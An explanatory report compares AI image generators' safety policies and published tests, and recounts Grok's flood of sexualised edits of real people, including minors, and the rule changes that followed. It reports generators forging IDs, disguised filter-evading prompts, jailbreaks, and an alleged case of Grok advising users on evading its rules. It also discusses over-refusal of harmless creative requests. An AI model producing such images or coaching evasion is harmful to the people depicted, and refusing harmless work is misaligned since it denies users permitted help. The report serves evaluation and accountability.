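Researchers at the University of Chicago, led by the doctoral student Lan Gao, compared the public policies of 14 popular generative AI tools and read more than a thousand Reddit posts about how such tools treat their users. Most companies carefully listed what they prohibit, from hate speech to copyright violations, but scattered the details across terms of service, FAQs and support pages. Few explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

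Users on Reddit generally said that the tools were good at blocking obvious abuse, such as explicit pictures and scams. They complained more about refusals of harmless work. Novelists could not get violent scenes for historical or fantasy stories, and artists ran into filters that misread an ambiguous word. The same request could succeed or fail depending on the day or the account. These posts are better evidence of over-refusal than of effective blocking, because people annoyed by a refusal have more reason to post about it than people who obtained a harmful picture.

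According to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026), those three companies had published plans for the midterms by June 2026, but no other major platform had made a public statement about generative AI in those elections. Anthropic has no image generator, so only two of the companies that make one had published a plan.

### Pictures of named people

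The widest differences between companies are over real people. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) gives the results:

| Product | What it did with the fifteen people |
|---|---|
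| Grok (xAI) | Allowed all of them |
| Meta AI | Allowed all except Taylor Swift |
| Gemini (Google) | Allowed several, including Donald Trump and Taylor Swift, after Google relaxed its policy that month |
| ChatGPT, with its 4o image generator (OpenAI) | Allowed about half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris |
| Sora, a video app (OpenAI) | Allowed almost none, unless the person had opted in |

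In August 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT Plus had refused a request for a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box, but Grok had accepted it.

The Tow Center's test is a fair guide to which people a generator will draw, but a weaker guide to harm. A picture of a politician at a protest can be satire or an illustration for a true story, and the researchers didn't ask for anything more damaging. Accepting a request also didn't guarantee a good likeness. Grok and Meta AI both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, and neither succeeded.

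OpenAI was strict with Sora and, at the same time, moderate with ChatGPT. It explained that highly realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about likeness and deception. Ranking companies by a single product can mislead. In the Tow Center's tests, OpenAI would rank as the most cautious company on Sora alone but in the middle on ChatGPT alone.

Sora was strict about people but not about falsehoods. In the same month, NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* (2025) reported that the app produced videos of false claims in 80% of tests. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked for made-up events, many of which can be shown without a famous person. The two results fit the pattern from 2024, when Image Creator blocked every request about the candidates but failed on three quarters of those about voting.

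### The 2026 midterms

In August 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published a study of AI and false claims about elections. Lawrence Norden, one of its authors, described the tests to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers picked conspiracy theories that come back at every election, such as rigged machines and fake ballots, and asked the major chatbots to write 100 prompts that would produce false evidence for these theories.

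Most of the chatbots refused because the material would be deceptive. Grok wrote the prompts, with a warning that some could lead to civil unrest. The researchers then gave the prompts to the image tools, and every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive pictures. Norden was surprised that some tools made the fakes more convincing than requested by adding government seals or real officials.

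The chatbots differed much more in whether they would write the prompts than the image tools did in whether they would draw them. A company whose chatbot refuses to plan a disinformation campaign can still sell an image generator that will illustrate one if users request the images one at a time without mentioning the campaign.

Shortly before the vote, the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported that only one company showed real safety improvements. That company was probably OpenAI, since Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, reported that the standard version of ChatGPT answered the Brennan Center's requests for photographs of election fraud with cartoon-style drawings, in line with a rule OpenAI had introduced that year. If so, the other five generators had either not changed or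 become more willing to fulfill such requests as the election approached.

A week later OpenAI looked much worse. NewsGuard asked ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released on 8 September, for incriminating pictures of 20 real candidates, ten Democrats and ten Republicans. All 20 requests broke OpenAI's own rules, but the generator fulfilled 16. One picture showed a Republican Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although there is no evidence that the two ever met.

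Infobae suggests two reasons why the results were so different. The Brennan Center tested the standard version of ChatGPT and asked for scenes of fraud, while NewsGuard tested the newest generator and asked for named people. The difference by type of request reverses the pattern of 2024, when OpenAI's generator blocked images of every candidate but made images of ballots in dumpsters. By late 2026, OpenAI had a safeguard aimed at scenes of fraud, but its protection of named candidates was failing.

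NewsGuard made only 20 requests, of which 16 succeeded. If those were a random sample of such requests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. NewsGuard also tested only one company, so its result doesn't show whether Google or xAI would have done better. The result is enough to show that the tested generator's safeguards against this kind of request were weak.

Journalists found that ChatGPT's response also depends on the wording of the request and the country it concerns. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT produced only drawings when asked to show someone stuffing an American drop box. Clubic's *Face aux deepfakes électoraux, OpenAI mise sur une parade inattendue* reported that a similar request about a French town hall ended in a photorealistic picture.

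Outside these tests, NewsGuard identified 30 false claims about the midterms that had gone viral since February 2026, and people had used AI-made images to spread 23% of them.

### Sexual images, violence and hate

Most tests of hosted generators have been about politics. An exception is *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It used three sets of requests to compare two leading image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

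The first set had 315 openly harmful requests in eight categories, including sexual content, violence, hate and public figures. A classifier judged the pictures. Both generators refused about 21% of the requests, but the outcome was safe for 52% of them with Google's generator and 40% with ByteDance's. (The paper's summary gives 60% and 48%, also a 12-point gap.) The refusal rates were equal, so the gap comes from the pictures the generators made. Google's often toned the request down, for example by leaving out the nudity, and ByteDance's did so less often.

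Both did badly on violence, where more than 69% of the pictures were unsafe, and on disturbing content, where more than 76% were. They did better with public figures and copyrighted characters, and they refused requests for sexual content most often. The open-weight generators that Zhang and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

For the second set, Ma and colleagues used requests that other researchers had designed to get past filters, with 100 each for nudity, gore and hate. These are the results on the harder of two collections:

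| | Google: harmful pictures | Google: refusals | ByteDance: harmful pictures | ByteDance: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25% | 2% | 12% | 58% |
| Violence and gore | 25% | 10% | 19% | 57% |
| Hate | 33% | 43% | 84% | 11% |

Ma and colleagues give Google's generator an overall score of 54% here and ByteDance's 20%, but they count only harmless pictures as safe, not refusals. In their test with plain wording, they counted refusals as safe too. Doing the same here raises the scores to 72% and 62%, and ByteDance's generator is then ahead on nudity and gore. It is far behind only on hate, where it often drew racist imagery and historical hate symbols.

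The right way to count refusals depends on whose interests we consider. A refusal protects the person who would be shown nude just as well as a harmless picture does, but it inconveniences a customer with an innocent request. A generator that refuses 58% of the time may be refusing many innocent requests too.

The third set tested compliance with China's rules for generative AI services. Google's generator produced prohibited pictures for 28.0% of these requests, and the generator from ByteDance, a Chinese company, did so for 32.5%. Both were weak on privacy and copyright, where a picture can break a rule without looking shocking.

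There is little evidence on how the most popular American products compare on sexual and violent images. Researchers at the security firm Mindgard got such images out of both ChatGPT and Grok in 2026, although Grok refused when reporters tried it, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. This shows that neither product is safe against determined people, but not how often either one fails.

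### Forged documents and dangerous diagrams

Generators can now write legible text, so they can also make false records, fake warning notices and instructions. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Alibaba and ByteDance on 669 requests of this kind. The pictures can look inoffensive and still be used to cause harm, as with forged credentials, simulated web pages for fraud, and a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children dangerous advice about medicine.

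The generators refused an average of only 2.45% of these requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 5.38%. Three AI models then scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how fully it fulfilled the harmful purpose. People also rated 300 of the pictures, and their ratings agreed closely with the models' scores.

| Generator | Requests refused | Average harm score (1 to 5) | Pictures scoring above 4 |
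|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 4.93 | 95% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 2.5% | 4.84 | 86% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (xAI) | 1.1% | 4.76 | 79% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite (ByteDance) | 2.5% | 4.37 | 38% |
| Wan 2.7 Image (Alibaba) | 0.5% | 3.68 | 17% |

OpenAI's generator refused the most requests of the 11, but its results were the most dangerous because it was the best at drawing what the user wanted. Alibaba's Wan refused almost nothing and still did the least damage, because it was the worst at following requests. DreamStudio's moderate score in 2024 was also due to its weakness at following requests. A competitor with a weaker model can therefore look safer than the leader without doing anything about safety, and it will lose this advantage when its model improves.

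Copying a leader's output classifier wouldn't help much here either. Zhu and colleagues ran five widely available detectors on 500 of the harmful pictures. Given only the picture, the best detector caught 44% and the worst 1.6%. A method that checked separately for each kind of harmful use caught 90.8% and flagged none of 200 harmless pictures. So better filters are possible, but companies would have to look for a different kind of harm than most filters are designed to catch.

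The same weakness appeared in an earlier test of fake identity papers. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that 69 of 75 attempts on 16 models produced a passport, driving licence or identity card of some quality. Five models, including ChatGPT's, Google's and xAI's, made documents that could fool a human reviewer. AI or Not sells software that detects AI-made images, so it benefits from alarming results, and it made fewer than five attempts per model on average.

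Google's Gemini and Imagen 4 Ultra and xAI's Grok made realistic identity papers for minors in their ordinary apps. ChatGPT and the design tool Recraft refused on safety grounds, but both complied when testers sent the same requests through developer access (the API). The API is also easier to build into automated fraud, according to Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*.

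### Why the rankings disagree

In headline figures, OpenAI's image generator was the safest in March 2024, middling in October 2025, and very poor in October 2026. Some of that change may be real, but much of it comes from the choice of requests, since a list of famous names and a list of fraud scenes test different filters.

Greene and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used developer access because it let them send thousands of requests automatically. But a company can put filters in its app that developers' requests never pass through, as ChatGPT's treatment of minors' papers suggests. Anthropic raised this objection in 2026 when researchers tested how accurately text chatbots answer voters' questions. The researchers then compared developer access with the website and got similar results, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*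 (2026). Results therefore don't always differ between the two, so a careful tester has to check each product.

The ranking also depends on how the requests are worded. ChatGPT Plus had a perfect record in 2024 when requests were worded plainly. ByteDance's generator did fairly well on hate until the requests were disguised, making harmful pictures 23% of the time with the easier of Ma and colleagues' two collections of requests and 84% with the harder one. Disguised requests show what a determined user can get, but a leader's refusals mainly deter impulsive users, who are better represented by plain requests. Plain wording therefore deserves more attention than researchers tend to give it.

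Disguised requests don't necessarily produce worse results. Google's generator made unsafe pictures for about half of Ma and colleagues' plain requests but for only 28% of the disguised ones. The two sets covered different subjects and had different judges, with another AI model, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, judging the disguised set. Percentages are therefore comparable only between products within the same test, where the requests and the judge were the same.

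The most serious gap in the evidence is how often generators refuse harmless requests. A generator that refused everything would get a perfect score from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, NewsGuard, and Zhu and colleagues, because none of them sent matching harmless requests, such as an ordinary polling station or a genuine-looking form for a school play. Ma and colleagues deliberately removed harmless requests from their first set. OpenAI has measured responses to both harmful and harmless requests in its own tests, and Alibaba's researchers have done so for open models, but no published test does this for the main hosted competitors. If strict companies lose customers to lax ones, the size of the loss depends on how many harmless requests each company refuses.

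Outside tests also miss what a company does after an image is generated. OpenAI told NewsGuard that it bans election interference and takes action against users who attempt it. Closing an account may prevent further fakes after the first one, but outsiders can't see how many accounts OpenAI closes. OpenAI also says it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the 2024 election, but that count doesn't indicate how many other requests got through.

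### Results by kind of content

| Kind of content | What the comparisons found | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | On disguised requests, ByteDance's generator made harmful pictures 12% of the time and Google's 25% (Ma and colleagues). Alibaba's researchers got pornography from all five open models that they tested without filters. | Neither test concentrated on sexual images of real people, and neither included OpenAI, xAI or Midjourney. |
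| Children | Gemini, Imagen 4 Ultra and Grok made fake identity papers for minors in their apps. ChatGPT and Recraft refused there but complied through developer access (AI or Not). | These were not sexual images. Public comparisons of those are scarce, probably because making them is a crime even for a tester in many countries. |
| Public figures | At a protest, Grok allowed all fifteen people, Meta AI fourteen, ChatGPT about half and Sora almost none (CJR). A year later ChatGPT Images 2.5 made 16 of 20 compromising fakes of candidates (Infobae). | The protest scenes were mild, and the later test covered only OpenAI. |
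| Elections | In 2024 the failure rate on scenes of voting ran from 40% for DreamStudio to 75% for Image Creator (Center for Countering Digital Hate). In 2026 one company out of six clearly improved (Ahmed and Doyle). | Poor picture quality lowered some scores, and nobody counted refusals of harmless requests. |
| Violence | Google's and ByteDance's generators both did badly on plain requests. On disguised ones, they made harmful pictures 25% and 19% of the time (Ma and colleagues). | Only two companies took part, and people disagree about how much violence a generator should draw. |

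## What happened when xAI offered looser limits?

Grok was the only product in the Tow Center's test that drew all fifteen public figures. Its developer, Elon Musk's xAI, had set looser limits than its rivals since 2024 and was advertising them by 2025. xAI entered the market more than two years after DALL·E 2, so it could have copied the kinds of filter that OpenAI and Microsoft already used. It also ran Grok as a hosted model, so it could tighten the limits at any time.

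### A first tool with few limits

In August 2024, Musk's social network X gave paying users an image generator inside the Grok chatbot. The model came from Black Forest Labs, which later made FLUX.2. Reporters for NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* used the tool to get pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris holding firearms, a Nazi in a vaguely plausible uniform, and characters from *Finding Nemo*. Black Forest Labs' terms forbade users from presenting a picture as a photograph of a real event, but the tool would still generate the picture.

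The limits changed from day to day. On Wednesday of launch week, X users were posting nude pictures that they said the tool had made, but on Thursday NPR's reporters couldn't get it to make any. By Friday the tool had stopped drawing people with guns, although it still accepted a request for a "model gun". The chatbot suggested a "banana gun" as an alternative, and that prompt also produced realistic weapons.

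X gave every subscriber access and then blocked requests as embarrassing pictures spread, the reverse of a staged release. Meanwhile, Musk reposted praise for the tool and advertised the $8 monthly subscription.

### "Spicy" mode

In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy" mode for sexual content to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Musk held that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A group of American attorneys general later complained that xAI had used its permissiveness as a selling point, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*.

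Musk's rule requires an image generator to correctly tell imaginary people from real ones, and adults from children, every time it produces nudity, which a generator that produces none never has to do. A filter for famous names doesn't protect an unknown woman. The obvious precaution is to assume that every uploaded photograph shows a real person and refuse to undress anyone in it. xAI had no effective safeguard of this kind when it opened photo editing to everyone on X in December 2025.

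### The flood of edited photographs

A user could reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok and request a change, such as putting the woman in a bikini. Grok's account then posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post.

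On 31 December Musk shared pictures Grok had made of him in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

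Three groups then estimated how many of the pictures were sexual:

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Method | An AI model, with 100 images checked by hand | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | AI-assisted analysis |
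| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualised pictures of women | Sexual positions, revealing clothing or sexual fluids, for anyone |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The estimates are close, considering that the groups counted different things. The Times counted only women and chose a cautious figure, while the Center also counted men and children. In AI Forensics' sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women.

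None of the three measured consent. The Center's definition would cover Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, as well as an edit that a model had requested of her own photograph. The three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised pictures, and the number of non-consensual ones must be lower. That number is probably still very large, because most requests appeared under other people's posts.

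AI Forensics found that 2% of its images, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexual. Bouchaud reviewed them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. In most of the other cases, a teenager had posted a picture of herself and asked Grok for something harmless, such as showing her as a ballerina, and men had then replied asking for bikinis or worse, which Grok also produced.

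The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000. Grok made about 4.6 million images in the period, or 230 for each one sampled, which implies a total of about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could put it outside that range, because it is hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an AI-made picture.

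Sites for sexual fakes existed long before this. One of the largest, Mr. Deepfakes, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. An explicit video is usually worse for its victim than a bikini picture, so Grok's larger numbers don't mean proportionally more harm. But Grok's pictures reached a much wider public, and the person depicted could find them under her own post. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, told the Times that earlier tools lacked Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

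### What xAI changed, and when

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January, a post on Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. Musk had at first laughed at the pictures and praised the growth in X's users, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, but subscribers could still use it to undress people in images.

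On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. PBS News described this as Musk beginning to bow to pressure.

On X the measures worked fairly well. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Some of the fall may be due to the change in who could use the tool, since paying users may ask for different things. Still, xAI took about two weeks from the start of the flood to make a change that its rivals' products had never needed. It had known of their stricter rules for years, but their example was evidently not enough. The company acted only once governments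 were investigating, two countries had announced bans and Apple had threatened to remove the app.

The new block was also narrow. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The changes did not apply to Grok's own website and app, where pictures are private by default. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* had already described a cache of about 1,200 links to pictures and videos made there, including violent sexual scenes. The Internet Watch Foundation reported that people had used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

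Removal was also slow. Virginia's attorney general alleges that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center identified were still public at least a week later, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*.

### What reporters found afterwards

According to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), nine Reuters reporters sent Grok dozens of requests in February and found that it still made sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the person in the photograph had not consented. In April, NBC News found that sexualised pictures and short videos of real women were still appearing on X, according to NewsX.

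WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) followed in June. Its reporters went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website, and dozens led to sexualised pictures or videos, some of them photorealistic. The people shown included celebrities and US Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The pictures disappeared from the site after WIRED contacted the company.

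WIRED's review can't show how often Grok failed, because people had chosen to make these links public. The posts also had no dates, so some of the pictures may predate the January limits. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users on Reddit and deepfake forums complained that Grok had become stricter. Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist quoted in the article, acknowledged some changes but thought xAI had still not reached "the standard of the other mainstream tools".

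### xAI's defence

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. When two American states sued in November, the company responded that "protecting children is non-negotiable" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). It said that its terms prohibited sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without their consent, and that people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken those terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said that it had promptly tightened its protections and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics.

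Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes*, reports the most specific claim. The company says it now automatically screens every request before Grok makes a picture and every picture afterward, and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police where it sees reason to. As described, this is the same combination of prompt filter, output classifier and account bans that OpenAI had used for DALL·E 2.

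The claim that users circumvented Grok's safeguards doesn't fit December. The most common words in the requests that Bouchaud collected included "put", "remove" and "bikini", which suggests that users were asking directly. xAI could argue that most of the pictures didn't break its rule because a bikini picture isn't explicit, but AI Forensics also recorded Grok fulfilling plainly explicit requests about a teenager's photograph. The claim fits June better, when users were getting pictures by avoiding explicit words and describing scenes indirectly.

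xAI has also argued that the user is responsible. In January an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to TechSpot (2026). In August xAI sued an Arkansas photographer whom it accused of using Grok to make sexual images of underage clients. gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026) describes the company's position as being that the photographer bears full legal responsibility.

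Anyone who does this deserves punishment, but that doesn't make the toolmaker blameless, particularly when the tool runs on the toolmaker's computers. Unlike Stability AI, which could not see what people did with Stable Diffusion on their own computers, xAI could see every request, and it says it now checks them all.

Jess Asato, a British lawmaker, is suing over sexualised images of her, and the company replies that obviously fictitious AI-made material can't breach a person's right to privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Like Mostaque's hope that people would learn to distrust pictures, this argument wrongly assumes that the images do harm only by deceiving viewers.

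It is unclear how well the current filters work. Virginia's investigators reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes advised users on how to evade them. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but xAI has published little to refute it. In 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner similarly found that the company had not shown that its safeguards worked.

### Did looser limits pay?

Grok became much more popular during the scandal. Its daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, and its share of American chatbot app users rose from 12.0% to 15.2%, according to data from the research firm Apptopia reported by VKTR. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* ranked Grok among the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's store for the first time, with about 7 million downloads in January. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said on 6 January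 that X had just had its highest engagement ever, but he did not mention the pictures.

However, most of Grok's growth came earlier. Its share was 1.6% in January 2025 (Kantrowitz, 2026), and it gained nearly fourteen percentage points over the next year, about ten of them before the scandal. January 2026 was Grok's fourth straight month of growth, according to Similarweb figures in AIgazine. Looser limits may have helped in those months too, because Spicy mode had been available since August 2025.

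Google's Gemini also gained market share, though it refused many of the requests that Grok accepted. Over the same year, its share rose from 14.7% to 25.2% by Apptopia's measure, while ChatGPT's fell from 69.1% to 45.3% (Fortune, 2026). If customers were leaving ChatGPT mainly to escape its limits, Gemini should have gained much less.

Picture quality can't explain Grok's popularity in early 2026. Mint found that Grok Imagine ranked 70th on Artificial Analysis's image leaderboard and didn't appear on LMArena's image leaderboards. OpenAI's and Google's generators led most of these rankings. The ranked version ran on xAI's Grok 2 model, so its position may understate the quality of the update xAI released in February. When Zhu and colleagues later tested image generators on forging documents, Grok's newer generator followed harmful requests almost as well as OpenAI's and Google's.

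Mint thought Grok Imagine's main advantage was that X users could use it without leaving the site. That could explain much of the January surge, even apart from demand for sexual images, because a free editing tool had just become available to hundreds of millions of people and its owner was promoting it. But a large share of what people did with the tool was sexual, so a strict version would presumably have attracted some of the same curiosity while producing far fewer pictures.

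SpaceX's filing for its stock market launch, summarised by Social Media Today, shows about 6.3 million paid subscribers to X and Grok combined, and subscription revenue that grew by $365 million in 2025. In May 2026 SpaceX also told investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok, according to IBTimes UK. At the $8 a month that Musk advertised in 2024, covering that sum would take about 5.5 million extra subscribers for a year, almost as many as the two services have in total.

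In the two-company game, this is a large penalty, and looser limits very probably didn't bring in enough subscription revenue to cover it. But the calculation leaves out that some subscribers pay more than $8, more users can mean more advertising, and a growing chatbot makes the company more valuable to investors. SpaceX may also end up paying less than it set aside, or it may pay more, since the two states sued after it made the provision. The same filing listed Spicy mode as a business risk that could bring "reputational harm", but SpaceX still prepared one of the largest stock market launches ever. A smaller company with the same product might not have survived the lawsuits.

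xAI acted as though the looser product was worth keeping. On 2 February 2026, during the investigations, it released Grok Imagine 1.0 and announced that users had made 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, according to Social Media Today (2026). The company didn't say how many were sexual.

### How rivals reacted

No major rival copied the feature that caused the scandal. OpenAI came closest to offering an adult product. In October 2025, two months after Spicy mode appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. Competition with Grok may have influenced this decision, but the plan was much narrower. According to Parameter, it covered only text and would have kept the ban on explicit pictures, audio and video.

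OpenAI delayed the mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It was also cutting back on other products and announced the closure of its Sora video app the same week. None of these reasons involves Grok. The scandal may have made investors more nervous, but OpenAI had enough reason to stop without it.

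There is also little sign that the scandal made other companies tighten their rules. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney already kept explicit pictures out of their products, so they could leave their rules unchanged while xAI moved closer to them. In June, WIRED's reporters tried the prompts behind some of Grok's pictures on other chatbots. ChatGPT and Meta AI refused them, but Gemini accepted one and drew a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Google declined to comment.

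## Do cautious companies loosen their rules when rivals are looser?

OpenAI and Google kept explicit pictures out of their products throughout the Grok scandal, but both have relaxed other limits since 2022. A company that loosens its rules after a looser rival's release may be reacting to that rival. It may also be responding to political pressure or to customers' complaints about over-refusal, or it may have better filters or have learned from use which of its fears were justified. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a company has reason to mention only the flattering ones. The best evidence is the order of events and what the company's own staff wrote about them. This evidence suggests that competition made the leading companies move sooner, but it is weaker on whether looser rivals determined the new rules.

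### The end of DALL·E's waiting list

On 28 September 2022, 37 days after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, OpenAI let anyone sign up for DALL·E. VentureBeat linked the announcement to the growing number of more accessible rivals, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's new chief information officer wrote the same day that his company was "putting the open back in AI".

OpenAI gave its own reasons, saying it had strengthened its filters against sexual and violent requests, found new ways to detect misuse, and learned from how people used the generator. More than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, up from about 70,000 a day in the spring. If OpenAI's system had still flagged at most 0.05% of images, as it did in the spring, reviewers would have faced up to 1,000 flags a day. The true rate was probably higher, because OpenAI had chosen the first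 users, but its claim to be ready was plausible.

The timing is mixed evidence that competition pushed OpenAI to open its service. OpenAI announced its million invitations on 20 July, a month before Stable Diffusion's release, so it was already moving that way. But that announcement came eight days after Midjourney opened to everyone. Miles Brundage had also said in the spring, about the first preview, that some of his colleagues wanted to release because others were catching up, and that pressure must have grown by September.

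Competition may therefore have led OpenAI to end its staged release sooner, but OpenAI did not loosen its content rules at the same time. By its own account, its filters were stricter than before. Politics and over-refusal don't help explain the end of the waiting list, which kept people out regardless of what they wanted to draw. The one clear relaxation of a content rule in DALL·E 2 was that OpenAI later let people upload faces again, citing its better filters.

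### The looser rules of March 2025

OpenAI changed its rules in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The fullest account of its reasons is Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, published the week of the launch. Jang had been DALL·E's product manager in 2022 and by then led OpenAI's work on how its models behave. She described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

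| Subject | Rule from March 2025 | Jang's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | ChatGPT may draw them unless they join an opt-out list | OpenAI should not decide who is important enough to protect |
| Requests about appearance, such as making a person heavier | Allowed | Refusing implies that the trait itself is offensive |
| Hate symbols, such as swastikas | No complete ban, but OpenAI tries to detect and refuse harmful uses | A complete ban would also block education and serious discussion |
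| People under 18 | Stronger protections | OpenAI chose to play it safe |

Jang also argued more generally that AI company employees are bad at guessing what people will do with a new tool and should not decide what others may create. She thought they undervalued ordinary humour and connection because they tend to ask whether a small pleasure, such as a better joke picture, is worth a hypothetical worst case. She added that people notice the harm a release causes but rarely the good a refusal prevents. She mentioned the phrase "invisible graveyards", which comes from arguments about patients who die while regulators delay a drug, but found it too morbid for pictures.

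She expected critics to say that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and she replied that this did not do justice to the team's research, debates and care for users and society. She quoted a colleague, Jason Kwon, who compared a model that refuses everything to a ship that stays in the harbour. She also said that changing the rules after feedback from real use was the purpose of gradual release, not a sign of failure.

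This only partly answers the charge. OpenAI's written rules forbade less than before, however carefully the staff had debated them. Jang gave no figures on whether more harm resulted. OpenAI's own safety scores for the new generator look good, but they can't show whether harm increased, because a looser rule changes what counts as safe. A picture of a politician that DALL·E 2's filter should have stopped could count as a correct result in 2025.

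The opt-out list is the weakest part of the policy. It works best for celebrities, whose agents and lawyers will hear about the list and know how to join it. It also protects only the person depicted, so if a politician doesn't opt out, voters can still be deceived by a fake of that politician. OpenAI was stricter about uploaded photographs. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, prohibits users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent.

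When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, it used a similar opt-out for celebrities who didn't want to appear in users' videos, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes*. Inappropriate videos followed, and OpenAI tightened the rules under pressure from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. At the request of Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, it also stopped users from making videos of him. In a joint statement with the estate, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. That principle is hard to reconcile with an opt-out list, which permits pictures until somebody objects.

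### Why OpenAI loosened them

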